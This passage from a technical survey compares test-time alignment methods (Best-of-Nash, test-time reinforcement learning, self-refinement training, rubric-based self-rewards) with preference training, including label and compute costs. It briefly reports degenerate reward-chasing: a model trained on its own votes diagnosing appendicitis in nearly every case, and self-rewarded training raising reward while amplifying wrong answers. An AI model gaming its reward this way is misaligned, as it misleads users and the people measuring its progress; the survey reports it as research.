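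According to the abstract, the new method outperforms Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, but it scored lower on three of the seven measures, including both AlpacaEval figures. It raised the Arena-Hard 2 score of Qwen-3-Plus, a commercial model, from 47.3% to 72.1%, but lowered its length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 score from 65.1% to 57.6%. One clear advantage over test-time preference optimization is that it also raised the reward scores of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Mo and colleagues suggest that a small model can compare concrete answers more easily than it can interpret an abstract critique.

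### What preference labels add

If several attempts at a maths problem give the same number, that is some evidence that the number is right, because wrong answers tend to differ from one another. But similarity between drafts of a condolence letter shows only how the model usually writes such letters. *REAR* (2026) points out that response quality in preference tasks is holistic and doesn't reduce to a simple answer that a program could verify.

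Preference labels can also reverse the model's ranking of two answers, for example by putting a frank reply above a more probable flattering one. Sharpening would make the flattering reply even more probable relative to the frank one.

The benefit of human labels depends on what the model has already learned from its training text. On the Alpaca comparisons, a model fine-tuned on labels from ICM did slightly better than one fine-tuned on human labels, so the base model has apparently already learned much of what most people find helpful. Human labels should matter more when the preference is unusual, belongs to one person or group, or conflicts with common writing habits.

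A written description of a user's preferences can sometimes replace human labels. *REAR* splits the reward into one part for the question and another for the user's preferences stated in the text, and a developer can change the weight of the second part. But many people find it easier to choose between two answers than to explain their choice, and in those cases the labels contain information that no instruction supplies.

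Putting the labels in the prompt doesn't always solve this. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) studied reward models that receive a user's earlier choices as examples and should predict that user's next choice. The models largely failed to use which response the user had preferred. The paper instead uses the choices to update a small set of weights for each user at test time, which is a small-scale form of retraining.

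### Preferences that no single score can represent

A reward model gives each answer one number, so it can't represent every pattern of preferences. Suppose a third of users rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another third rank them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No three scores can match all three of these majority preferences.

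Hosseini and colleagues therefore use a preference model, which estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, and treat choosing an answer as a game. Their method, Best-of-Nash, samples N answers, compares every pair, and assigns them probabilities so that none would beat an answer drawn at random with those probabilities more than half the time. In the example, each answer gets a probability of one third. A faster version starts with equal probabilities and repeatedly multiplies each one by exp(win rate / β). This is the reweighting from the RLHF solution, with the answer's current win rate as the reward.

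The team tested both versions with 64 samples from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A judge model compared the results with reference answers for 100 prompts from each dataset. The figures are percentage win rates, with draws counted as half a win.

| Dataset | One sample | Best-of-Nash | Faster version |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summaries) | 62.9 | 73.5 | 73.1 |
| HelpSteer2 (general helpfulness) | 44.1 | 68.8 | 67.8 |
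| UltraFeedback (following instructions) | 23.9 | 48.8 | 46.7 |

On TLDR, both versions performed about as well as a copy of the model trained with DPO. The team left the other two datasets out of this comparison because the copy's DPO training had used them. The result therefore shows that test-time search can match preference training on a task outside the training data, but not how the two compare on tasks the DPO model was trained on.

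The theoretical guarantee is also weaker than it looks. The possible error grows with the preference model's mistakes and with a coverage number, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the least likely answer. The guarantee requires more samples than that number, and a language model's rarest answers are so improbable that 64 samples are far too few. The evidence for the method therefore comes from the experiments.

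### Learning an unknown reward from labels

Most of this theory takes a reward model or preference model as given. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, from August 2026, studies when labels are enough to learn what counts as good. Each answer is either good or bad, and a fixed model produces a good one with probability at least γ. The learner sees some prompts, each with several sampled answers and labels marking the good ones, and must then pick a good answer from the samples for a new prompt.

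Sampling a good answer is easier than recognising it. If γ is 20%, 15 samples include a good answer at least 95% of the time. Whether the learner can recognise it depends on how varied the possible standards are. The "alignment dimension" measures this variety. It is the largest number d of answer pairs such that, for each of the 2ᵈ ways to pick a winner in every pair, some possible standard calls all the winners good and all the losers bad. The labels for some of these pairs therefore don't determine the labels for the others. The paper proves that learning is possible exactly when the alignment dimension is finite.

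When it is infinite, an adversary can always choose a standard for which the training labels leave most new pairs undecided, and the learner does no better than chance on those pairs. The poems about the sun were an extreme case because the method had no labels.

When the dimension is finite, the successful method learns to compare pairs of answers, runs a tournament among the samples and returns the answer with the most wins. Two more familiar strategies can fail:

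- **Learning a pass/fail reward and then searching for a pass.** Suppose a summary is good if it is below a length limit that differs for every prompt, and the model always writes one summary just below the limit and one just above it. A rule learned from other prompts can't tell which of the two passes. Choosing the shorter one always works.
- **Accepting only answers that are good under every standard the labels allow.** Suppose the first of two answers is always good except on one unknown prompt, where only the second is certain to be good. On a new prompt neither answer is beyond doubt, so the cautious rule rejects both. Choosing the first would almost always be right.

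RLHF's reward models give numerical scores. If the score fell as a summary got longer, choosing the summary with the highest score would give the correct result in the example. The first failure therefore does not show that ordinary reward models are unsuitable. The paper does not establish whether numerical rewards avoid the problem in general. It also assumes labels that mark individual answers as good or bad, while RLHF usually collects comparisons between answers.

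### Whether test-time methods can replace RLHF

Li and colleagues call their method a practical alternative to preference training, and Hosseini and colleagues write that test-time search can substitute for fine-tuning if the preference model is good enough. A case for doing without RLHF and its labels altogether would need three premises:

1. RLHF only moves a model towards π*.
2. Test-time search can find answers as good as those from π* while the weights stay fixed.
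3. The reward that defines π* is available without human labels.

The first premise describes the objective correctly, but RLHF is only one part of a longer process. The "unaligned" models in these experiments had all gone through instruction tuning. The experiments therefore show that test-time search can sometimes replace the preference stage if the model already follows instructions well.

The second premise holds when the model produces good answers often enough to sample them, and Hosseini and colleagues accept that fine-tuning is still necessary when it doesn't. Reinforcement learning also has to sample an answer before it can reward it, but its progress carries over from one round to the next. If training raises an answer's probability from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, the next round samples it ten times as often, while best-of-N starts from the original probability with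 every query. Test-time preference optimization partly avoids this limit because its critiques change the context and make new answers more likely, but only within a single query and only if the model can act on the critiques.

The third premise is false for every method here that approached or beat preference training on open-ended answers. Test-time preference optimization, the textual self-attention network and Best-of-Nash all depend on a model fitted to preference data. Without that model, the program could use the language model's own probabilities as the reward, but its target would then be the power distribution.

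The closest substitute for human preference data is a language model that judges answers by a written rubric. Rafailov and colleagues describe earlier work that used such judgments to create training pairs for harmlessness, with the rubric as the only direct human input. A test-time method could use the same judge to choose among answers, replacing tens of thousands of human comparisons with a page of instructions. However, the judges in that work had been trained on human feedback.

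## Comparison with training a model on its own revisions and votes

Self-refinement training does the search for better answers in advance, so that the model is more likely to give one at once. The usual procedure is:

1. The model answers a set of prompts, either several times each or with several revisions.
2. A vote, a reward model, an answer key or a fixed rule picks the better outputs.
3. Training makes those outputs more probable as answers to the original prompts.
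4. The trained model generates the outputs for the next round.

Step 3 moves the gain into the weights because it leaves the drafts and critiques out of the prompt. Suppose a model solves 30% of problems at the first attempt and 50% after a revision. Training it to produce the revised solutions from the problem alone is meant to raise its first-attempt score towards 50%. The result depends heavily on step 2. *Refining Large Language Models with Self-Generated Data Through Iterative Training* warns that training on self-generated data without checking or filtering it can easily make a model worse.

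### Teaching a model to revise

Training on revisions makes sense only if they improve the answers, and often they don't. *Evolving LLMs' Self-Refinement Capability via Iterative Preference Optimization* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, which revised their answers three times with each of three prompts. A reward model scored the last revision lower than the first answer in all nine combinations of model and prompt. In the worst case, the score fell from 10.38 to −2.44.

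Their method, EVOLVE, therefore teaches the model to revise before using its revisions as data. It starts with existing preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt x, a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. With z as the instruction to revise, the loss for the first stage is

loss = −log π(y⁺ | x) − log π(y⁺ | x, y⁻, z)

The first term is ordinary instruction tuning. The second trains the model to write the better answer when the worse one is in its context.

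The next stage also teaches the model when to leave an answer alone. Let v(a → b) be β times the logarithm of the factor by which training has changed the odds of writing b instead of repeating a, when a is the answer in the context. The revision loss is

loss = [½ − v(y⁻ → y⁺)]² + [½ + v(y⁺ → y⁻)]²

At β = 0.1, the first term is zero when training has multiplied the odds of replacing the worse answer by e⁵, or about 148. The second is zero when training has divided the odds of making the better answer worse by the same factor. Together, the two terms train the model toward a high recovery rate and a low harm rate. EVOLVE adds the usual DPO loss to improve first answers as well.

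Zeng and colleagues applied both stages to the base version of Llama-3.1-8B. The model then answered 5,000 new prompts and revised each answer three times, and a reward model scored the results to create new preference pairs for more training. A second round used another 10,000 prompts. The table gives percentage scores for the first answer and for the answer after three revisions. The AlpacaEval 2 figures are adjusted for length.

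| Training so far | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage | 15.9 → 20.0 | 16.5 → 18.0 | 32.8 → 45.5 |
| Both stages | 19.1 → 28.8 | 17.4 → 23.5 | 38.3 → 42.4 |
| One round on its own revisions | 32.7 → 50.2 | 31.9 → 37.5 | 46.1 → 47.8 |
| Two rounds on its own revisions | 45.0 → 62.3 | 38.0 → 50.3 | 48.7 → 50.1 |
| Repeated DPO without revision, two rounds | 34.1 → 34.5 | 29.6 → 23.7 | 36.7 → 36.3 |

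On MATH, the gain from revising shrank from 12.7 points to 1.4 while first answers improved by 15.9 points, as one would expect if training moved the gain into the first answer. On AlpacaEval 2, first answers improved and revision also became more useful. The paper's claim that this small model beats GPT-4o is based on the 62.3% the model scored after three revisions, compared with 45.0% for its first answers.

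The reward model contributed much of the improvement. In a variant without it, a fixed rule always treated the third revision as better than the first answer. After two rounds of training, this variant's first answers scored 28.4% on AlpacaEval 2, and revision raised the score to 41.3%. Over those rounds, first answers gained 9.3 points with the rule and 25.9 with the reward model. The rule was also wrong fairly often. When Zeng and colleagues checked the rule's pairs with a reward model, the revision scored higher in 68.4% of them in the first round and 62.7% in the second.

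### Reinforcement learning on revisions

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for revising well instead of giving it revisions to imitate. SCoRe, an influential 2024 method, trains a model over several turns to correct itself without being told which answers are wrong. Later methods try to make revision more selective or to remove it from the finished system.

In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models to revise their reasoning as they write it. A judge model scores the final answer's accuracy from 0 to 1 against a reference answer. The training program compares this score with the average for ordinary answers to the same question. It adds 1 to the reward if the revised answer is clearly better, subtracts 1 if it is clearly worse, and subtracts 0.5 if there is little difference, which discourages pointless revision. Another part of the reward depends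 on the format.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on ten benchmarks from 55.9 to 61.7, but two benchmarks accounted for about four fifths of the net gain. MMLU rose from 46.0 to 75.0 and a summarisation test from 31.6 to 49.9, while a common-sense reasoning test fell from 64.7 to 57.0. Prompting the untrained model to revise in the same format lowered its average to 40.2. Training raised Qwen3-8B's average by 8.2 points and reduced the number of tokens by 41.6%.

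Zhuang, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Lifted State Policy Optimization*, went further and trained a model to give the improved answer in one pass. During training, a controller decides whether to revise the current answer, switch to another approach or stop. A scoring model gives each state an "energy", with lower values for better answers. The state consists of the answer's text and eight numbers that carry information about the revisions so far. The reward for a step is

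reward = energy before − energy after − cost of the edit − cost of the step

If the energy goes from 0.9 to 0.5, then to 0.6, then to 0.2, the rewards before deductions add up to 0.7, the same as for a direct move from 0.9 to 0.2. The model therefore gains nothing by making an answer worse and then repairing it. A second part of the training teaches the model to produce the lowest-energy answer directly from the question, so the finished system needs neither the controller nor the scoring model.

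Training raised Qwen3.5-27B's average single-answer score on six benchmarks from 65.9% to 71.8%. Reflection at test time, which used two passes, reached 71.9% but took 15.2 seconds per answer instead of 10.9. Training can therefore almost completely replace a test-time loop. Selecting good answers and fine-tuning on them was enough to reach 70.6%, so most of the benefit did not require the new reward. The training also relied on labels, because the scoring model learned from gold answers and from programs that test code.

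The evidence on SCoRe is inconsistent. Zhuang and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3.5-27B to 70.7%, but they argue that it rewrites too many correct passages because it has no penalty for extra steps. Han and colleagues found that it raised Qwen3-8B's average from 60.9 to 64.0 but lowered Qwen2.5-7B's from 55.9 to 48.2. Both teams tested SCoRe as a competitor to their own method, and its results may depend on how carefully they tuned it.

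### Test-time reinforcement learning

Test-time reinforcement learning turns majority votes on unlabelled test questions into rewards. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority answer and 0 if it doesn't. GRPO then adjusts the model's weights using 32 of the 64 answers to each question, and the process repeats with new votes.

Zuo and colleagues trained a separate copy of each model for each benchmark. The table shows percentage accuracy before and after training. AIME 2024 is a set of 30 difficult competition problems.

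| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, without long reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

A single answer from the trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more accurate, on average, than a majority vote among 64 answers from the original model. This is surprising because votes were the only training signal. If the model trained on one question in isolation, rewarding the most common answer would only make it more common. The trained model can beat the original vote only if training on some questions changes which answer is most common on others, for example by strengthening a step that many solutions share. Training also uses new votes as the model improves, so the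 rewards can become more accurate. On MATH500, accuracy rose almost as fast as it did with training on the correct answers.

Zuo and colleagues also point out that a wrong vote can produce many correct rewards. Suppose the right answer is 15, and ten samples contain three 12s, one 15 and six other numbers, all different. The answer 12 wins the vote, but those six numbers are also wrong, so they correctly receive a reward of 0. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2024, the first votes were right on only 37% of the questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct.

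The second figure is less reassuring than it seems. The untrained model was right about 13% of the time, so a program that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time, and the model would have learned nothing from it. In the example with the ten samples, only the three wrong 12s earn a reward, so training makes 12 more likely even though the scattered answers are correctly rejected.

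Some of the gain probably came from finishing answers properly. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 25.9% of the easiest MATH500 problems and 22.3% of the hardest, a strangely small difference. Its answers to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training, those answers averaged 624 tokens and the model solved 71.2% of the easiest problems. It was probably already able to solve many of them before training, but its answers rambled or hit the token limit.

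On the hardest problems, accuracy rose only to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge. Training also failed on AIME 2024 when they chose an unsuitable temperature or batch size. Mistral-Nemo-Instruct fell from 0.8% to 0% on that benchmark.

### Replacing the vote with a verifier or a rubric

Voting can favor a common wrong answer, so *Continuous Self-Improvement of Large Language Models by Test-time Training* (Moradi, Mudur and colleagues, 2025) uses a verifier instead. The verifier, a separate model trained to judge mathematical solutions, scores several answers to each test question. The program then fine-tunes the model on the highest-scoring answer if its score passes a high threshold, usually 0.99. Fine-tuning changes only small added sets of weights, called adapters, and leaves the original weights frozen.

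Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct solved 20.8% of MATH500 without help. Letting the verifier choose between two answers raised this to 24.0%, and training on the choices raised it to 28.0%. With 16 answers to choose from, the figures were 36.8% and 37.2%, so training added little. When the procedure was repeated on GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct eventually scored higher than a perfect verifier would have by choosing among the first set of answers. However, the paper's rule for when to stop compares accuracy from round to round, which requires gold labels.

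The paper also reports that its verifier method beat test-time reinforcement learning with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by an average of 38.3% to 32.5% on three benchmarks. But the verifier method's individual scores average 34.2%. It led by two problems on AIME 2024 and trailed on MATH500 by 54.2% to 61.8%. The verifier used by Moradi and colleagues is also limited to mathematics.

Neither approach suits a medical question that calls for a full written answer. For such questions, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *SERPO*, had the model write its own rubrics:

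1. A frozen copy of the starting model writes criteria for the question, such as whether the answer gives the warning signs of an emergency.
2. The model in training writes several answers. A frozen copy judges each one against each criterion, and the score is p(pass) / (p(pass) + p(fail)).
3. The program stores a good, a middling and a bad answer whose total scores are far apart.
4. The first frozen copy proposes new criteria that would explain the differences. The program drops criteria that repeatedly fail to separate the three groups.
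5. The weighted scores on the remaining criteria become the reward for training.

Using probabilities instead of pass or fail lets the reward distinguish a clear pass from a borderline one. The procedure is somewhat circular, though, because the current criteria rank the answers, and a criterion is kept if it agrees with that ranking. If the model wrongly favours long answers, its rubrics could preserve the bias.

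The benchmarks' own graders provide a separate check. Training on prompts from HealthBench, a medical benchmark, raised HealthBench scores by up to 20.63 points, and training on ResearchQA raised ResearchQA scores by up to 20.31. The average across six benchmarks, these two and four not used in training, rose by up to 8.06 points. The method needs no new human labels, though both starting models were already instruction-tuned.

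### Collapse under self-generated rewards

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) distinguishes intrinsic rewards, such as a model's own votes and confidence, from external ones. It finds that training on intrinsic rewards succeeds at first but later collapses, and that different methods fail in different ways. The paper's explanation is that these rewards sharpen the model's initial distribution, whether or not the most likely answers are right.

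Suppose 40% of a model's initial samples for a question give the same wrong answer and 30% give the correct one. If each round of training doubles the odds of the leading answer, training makes the wrong answer more common.

| Rounds of training | Wrong answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 30% |
| 1 | 57% | 21% |
| 2 | 73% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 8% |
| 5 | 96% | 2% |

The average reward rises with the wrong answer's share, so the model is improving by the training program's measure. Without gold labels, the growing agreement looks the same whether the leading answer is right or wrong. Real training is less predictable, because updates from other questions may correct the mistake or spread it. The same paper reports that incorrect majority votes can still improve reasoning.

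It also finds that small datasets prevent collapse, and it treats test-time training as a safe application. These findings fit the results of Zuo and colleagues, who trained on small benchmarks, but give less support to their hope of extending the method to massive unlabelled datasets.

### Training a separate classifier

A model's labels can also train a different model. In *Self Iterative Label Refinement via Robust Unlabeled Learning* (Asano, Kozuno and Baba, 2025), a language model sorts unlabelled texts into a "positive" and a "negative" pile. Both piles contain mistakes, but the positive pile should have a larger share of truly positive texts. A statistical method called unlabelled-unlabelled learning uses this difference to train a classifier.

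Suppose 80% of the first pile and 30% of the second are truly positive. For any classifier, let A and B be the average losses on the two piles when every text counts as positive. If P and N are the corresponding losses on the true positives and true negatives, then

A = 0.8P + 0.2N and B = 0.3P + 0.7N, so P = 1.4A − 0.4B

The training program can therefore estimate the loss on true positives without knowing which texts are positive. A similar calculation that counts every text as negative gives the loss on true negatives. The classifier learns to minimise the combined loss and then sorts all the texts again, which should make the piles purer for the next round.

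The team compared five rounds of this with prompted self-refinement on three hard tasks: judging the sentiment of posts about COVID-19, recognising patents on green plastics, and predicting how strongly molecules bind to a protein. Prompted revision helped GPT-4o slightly with the posts but made it less accurate on the other two tasks. DeepSeek-R1 scored high at first and did not improve. The classifier kept improving and overtook both, although it had learned from GPT models' imperfect labels. It could use patterns across the whole collection of texts, whereas a model revising one answer has only that text and its own critique.

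The method still uses some labels. Asano and colleagues either assumed that they knew the true share of positives in each pile or estimated it from 50 labelled examples, and their first prompt also contained a few labelled examples. The formula assumes that the true positives in the wrong pile resemble those in the right one. This assumption would fail if the language model misjudged nearly every sarcastic post but few others. The estimate also becomes unstable when the piles have similar shares of positives. With shares of 55% and 45%, the estimate is P = 5.5A − 4.5B, so small errors in A and B change it a lot.

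### Temporary and lasting changes

The methods differ in how far an improvement or a mistake can spread.

| | Voting or revision at test time | Training the main model | Training an adapter | Training a separate classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affects | One answer | All later answers | All later answers while attached | All inputs sent to the classifier |
| A wrong vote or revision | Ends with the query | Can influence later rounds | Can influence later rounds | Can influence later rounds |
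| How to undo it | Nothing to undo | Restore the old weights | Remove the adapter | Stop using the classifier |
| Needs the main model's weights | No | Yes | Yes | No |

Lasting changes can be useful. After Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark, it also did better on others. But a bad update can likewise make a model worse on tasks outside its training.

Restoring the old weights removes the good changes along with the bad. Developers can't easily remove the effect of one wrong vote, because training combines thousands of small adjustments to the same weights, and later votes come from the changed model. An adapter makes it easier to return to the original model, but its updates are just as hard to separate from one another.

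A revision loop can also build on a mistake, since each draft starts from the previous one, but the mistake doesn't carry over to the next query. Labels or notes that a program keeps in the prompt can mislead the model on later queries too, though people can read them and delete a bad one without losing the rest.

The choice often depends on access to the model's weights. Someone who uses a model through a commercial interface can sample several answers and vote among them, ask the model for revisions, or train a separate classifier on labels the model produces. Test-time reinforcement learning requires control of the weights or a provider willing to run the training.

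## Costs of collecting data and of computation

Developers who control a model's weights can pay once to train it, or leave it unchanged and pay extra for every answer. The cheaper choice depends mainly on how many queries the model will answer before it needs training again.

### The break-even number of queries

A method's total cost has a fixed part, F, and a part that grows with the number of queries, n:

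total cost = F + n × c

The fixed part pays for labels and training, and c is the cost of answering one query. Let F₁ and c₁ be the costs of a trained model, and F₂ and c₂ those of a test-time method. The two totals are equal when

n = (F₁ − F₂) / (c₂ − c₁)

Below this number the test-time method is cheaper, and above it the trained model is.

Li and colleagues estimated the computation needed for training and for test-time preference optimization with a 70-billion-parameter model, measured in PFLOPs (10¹⁵ arithmetic operations). Training with DPO on 64,000 examples takes about 72,840 PFLOPs. Test-time preference optimization takes about 9.3 PFLOPs per query, with a context of up to 4,096 tokens. The paper describes this as less than 0.01% of the computation for training, although the figures give 0.013%. More importantly, the percentage compares one query with a training run that serves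 every later query. After about 7,800 queries (72,840 / 9.3), test-time preference optimization has used as much computation as training.

| Queries per day | Time to break even | Daily cost of refinement |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 11 minutes | 128 training runs |
| 300 | 26 days | 4% of a training run |

Someone with only 300 queries in total would therefore save 96% of the computation by not training.

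The sum leaves out some computation. The trained model also has to answer each query, but this adds little. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so a 500-token answer from this model takes 0.07 PFLOPs. Preparing the training data adds more, about 22,400 PFLOPs if the five answers sampled for each prompt averaged 500 tokens. This raises the break-even point to about 10,300 queries, and failed or repeated training runs would raise it further.

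Users also wait longer for a refined answer. Generating the first batch of answers is one step, and each of the two rounds adds three more. These seven steps must run one after another, even with more hardware.

Developers pay the fixed cost again whenever they retrain, so n counts only the queries between two training runs. A service that receives 300 queries a day and retrains every month answers 9,000 queries between runs, which is close to the break-even point. The formula compares only costs, and the two methods may not give equally good answers.

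### What human preferences cost

The rankings used to train InstructGPT amount to between 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs of answers. According to Lambert, Meta collected nearly 3 million preference judgments for Llama 2 in 14 stages.

Lambert puts the price of one human preference at about $1 or more, and sometimes above $10 per prompt. One of the smaller contracts with a data company costs around $500,000 for six weeks of weekly deliveries. At $1 to $10 each, that would buy 50,000 to 500,000 comparisons. Buyers often discard much of the first batches while they and the company work out what they want. Lambert thinks developers have likely spent millions of dollars on preference data that never reached a final model.

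The labels also go out of date. Preference training seems to work best when people compare answers from the current model or a similar one, since each model makes its own kinds of mistakes. A team that improves its model may therefore need new comparisons even if people's preferences have not changed.

Some teams pay much less. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair. Each comparison took an annotator between ten seconds and five minutes, and the team produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week for about nine months. At that pace, it would have produced around 100,000 annotations, for at most about $80,000. The paper also says that humans fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, and 500,000 would have cost $50,000 to $350,000 at the same prices. Harder prompts and data companies' overheads may explain why Lambert's figures are higher.

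Collecting more labels doesn't always help. Adding 12 million unchecked preference pairs to Skywork's first set hardly improved the reward model. Performance rose steadily when people verified a small share of the pairs and an automatic process curated tens of millions more.

Large numbers of good labels can still be worth their price. With about 2,000 training examples, Shrivastava and colleagues found that simple label-free methods came close to gold labels. With about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels gained roughly another 10 percentage points on the mathematical and assistant tasks, while the label-free methods gained less and in most cases did not improve at all. Some fell to 50–55% accuracy, about the level of guessing. At $1 each, the 28,000 additional labels used for the ten-point gain would cost $28,000.

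### Preferences from other models

Lambert estimates that a preference label from an AI model costs less than one cent. For 100,000 comparisons, a developer would pay under $1,000 for AI labels and at least $100,000 for human labels.

Many projects could combine human and AI labels. In *RLTHF* (2025), GPT-4o first labels all the pairs, and people then correct a small number that the method selects as likely mistakes. Human labels for 6% of the pairs raised preference accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% on a dataset about helpful and harmless answers, and labels for 7% raised it from 78.8% to 88.0% on a summarisation dataset. At the prices above, labelling 100,000 pairs with 6% human labels would cost about $7,000. About one preference in ten would still disagree with the original human labels.

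Some comparisons need no judge. In *Lecture 8*, Lambert gives the example of asking a model to describe the ocean in lowercase letters. The developer samples one answer with the lowercase instruction and one without it, and a few lines of code confirm which answer is in lowercase. The label is free, but the method works only for requirements that a program can check.

Labelling answers with AI avoids paying annotators but requires computation. In *Less Data, Better Alignment*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2026) had Mistral-7B write 54,236 answers. They used copies of another model to score the answers for helpfulness, accuracy and concision, and kept only the 1,871 with clearly good or clearly bad scores. The table gives the computing time on A100 graphics processors (GPUs).

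| Method | Generating answers | Scoring | Training | Total GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI labels | 6.4 | 6.8 | 0.6 | 13.8 |
| DPO on 10,000 ready-made pairs | – | – | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with a ready-made reward model | – | 2.5 | 4.0 | 6.5 |

Making the labels took 96% of the computation. If a GPU-hour costs $3, each label the program kept cost about 2 cents. This is more than Lambert's estimate because the program threw away 28 answers for every one it kept. The totals make the ready-made pairs look cheaper than they were, because someone else paid to make them.

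Mistral-7B scored 7.50 out of 10 on 80 questions after training on the filtered set, compared with 7.08 after DPO and 7.41 before training. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly lower after the same procedure than before it. Several training methods can use the same labels, but Yao and colleagues say that each new model needs its own set.

### Who pays for a downloaded reward model

Li and colleagues used reward models that other teams had already trained, so they didn't need to buy labels. The developers of the reward models, or of the datasets behind them, had already paid for those. The cost per team can be very small when many teams share a reward model. If a thousand teams used one whose labels cost $80,000, the labels would cost $80 per team.

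Companies that buy human labels often can't share them, because the default terms of many contracts forbid publication. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it. Many new teams avoid the expense of buying labels by using AI feedback or a ready-made reward model.

Visitors to the website Arena compare answers from two models and supply their preferences without pay. According to Lambert, Arena's revenue reached a rate of about $100 million a year in 2026, about eight months after it began selling such tests to companies.

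A free reward model lowers the fixed cost of training and of test-time search by the same amount. Li and colleagues used the same reward model for DPO and their own method, so leaving out the price of its labels does not bias their comparison. If the reward model fails to capture what users want, both approaches need new labels. The price of labels is therefore seldom a reason to choose training over search, or the reverse. It matters more when one of the methods being compared needs no preference data.

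We can compare data and computation costs in dollars if we assume that a GPU performs 400 trillion operations a second and costs $3 an hour. At that rate, the DPO run costs about $150 and refining one query costs about 2 cents. A label-free method with the same cost per query would cost as much as a $500,000 labelling contract after 25 million queries. A service would take 25 days to reach that number at a million queries a day, or more than two centuries at 300 a day. This comparison is relevant only if the label-free answers are good enough, which is easier to establish for mathematics than for open-ended writing.

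### Training time and waiting time

Zhuang and colleagues measured the costs of data collection and computation for Qwen3.5-27B. In the table, LSPO (lifted state policy optimization) is their training method, and reflection is revision at test time.

| Method | Training, GPU-hours | Seconds per answer | Tokens per answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1,218 | 10.42 | 1,196 | 66.9% |
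| GRPO | 2,386 | 12.04 | 1,370 | 70.0% |
| LSPO | 2,983 | 10.93 | 1,265 | 71.8% |
| Reflection | – | 15.18 | 1,705 | 71.9% |

LSPO and reflection are about equally accurate, so they can be compared on time and tokens. LSPO saves 4.25 seconds and 440 tokens per answer. If reflection needs no setup and each second of waiting occupies one GPU, the time LSPO saves equals its 2,983 hours of training after about 2.5 million answers. That takes two and a half days at a million queries a day, or 23 years at 300 a day. The actual number of answers needed is probably higher, because a server usually works on many answers at once, so each second of waiting uses less than a GPU-second.

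This break-even point comes after about 300 times as many queries as the one for test-time preference optimization, mostly because reflection takes much less compute. By the rule of thumb above, generating 440 tokens with a 27-billion-parameter model takes 0.024 PFLOPs, while test-time preference optimization takes 9.3 PFLOPs per query. A developer therefore can't use the figure of 7,800 queries for other test-time methods.

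The computation needed for training varies just as widely. DPO took 1,218 GPU-hours here but only two in the experiment by Yao and colleagues, who trained a much smaller model on 10,000 pairs and adjusted a number of weights equal to only about 2% of the model's total. Training can also change how much computation each answer takes, because it can change the answer's length. Among the trained models in the table, the one trained with GRPO writes the longest answers.

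Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, timed training on a model's own votes, using a model with 0.6 billion parameters and the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K. Generating 32 answers to every question took 19 minutes. Training took another 107 minutes: 15 for a first stage with one labelled example and 92 for training on the votes. Ordinary fine-tuning on a large set of worked solutions took ten hours.

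If a single answer from the trained model is as good as a vote among 32 answers from the original, as Zuo and colleagues found for a larger model, each pass through the questions saves about 18 minutes. The total time saved then equals the training time after about 7,700 queries.

The one labelled example can keep a whole training run from failing. Wang and Heckel trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on a medical benchmark without the first stage. The model learned to give answers that matched the winner of its own votes by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of cases, and its accuracy was 25%.

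### Tokens and delay at test time

Two test-time methods can use about the same number of tokens but make users wait for very different lengths of time. If an answer has 500 tokens and a critique has 200, an initial answer followed by four rounds of critique and revision produces 3,300 tokens, and each step can start only after the previous one finishes. At about 110 tokens a second, roughly the speed that Zhuang and colleagues measured, the user waits 30 seconds, compared with 4.5 for a single answer. Voting among seven answers produces 3,500 tokens, but a server can generate all seven at once, so the user waits little longer than for one.

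Like revision, the original Metropolis-Hastings sampler for the power distribution is slow because it has to rewrite its text one step after another. Ji, Tutunov and colleagues cite a figure of about 8.8 times the computation of ordinary sampling on MATH500, which is less than a vote among 16 answers needs. But with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the sampler took 2.5 minutes per question on average, while their own took 13 seconds. The finished answers were about equally long, so the time saved came from avoiding the repeated rewriting.

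The new sampler's speedup depends on the model and the task. It cut the time from 4.1 to 0.36 minutes with Qwen2.5-32B, but only from 0.63 to 0.25 minutes with DeepSeek-Math-7B on GPQA. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the samplers' extra delay is hard to justify when a program can compare final answers, because the 16-answer vote was also more accurate than either sampler on MATH500. The samplers make more sense when a program can't compare the answers to count votes.

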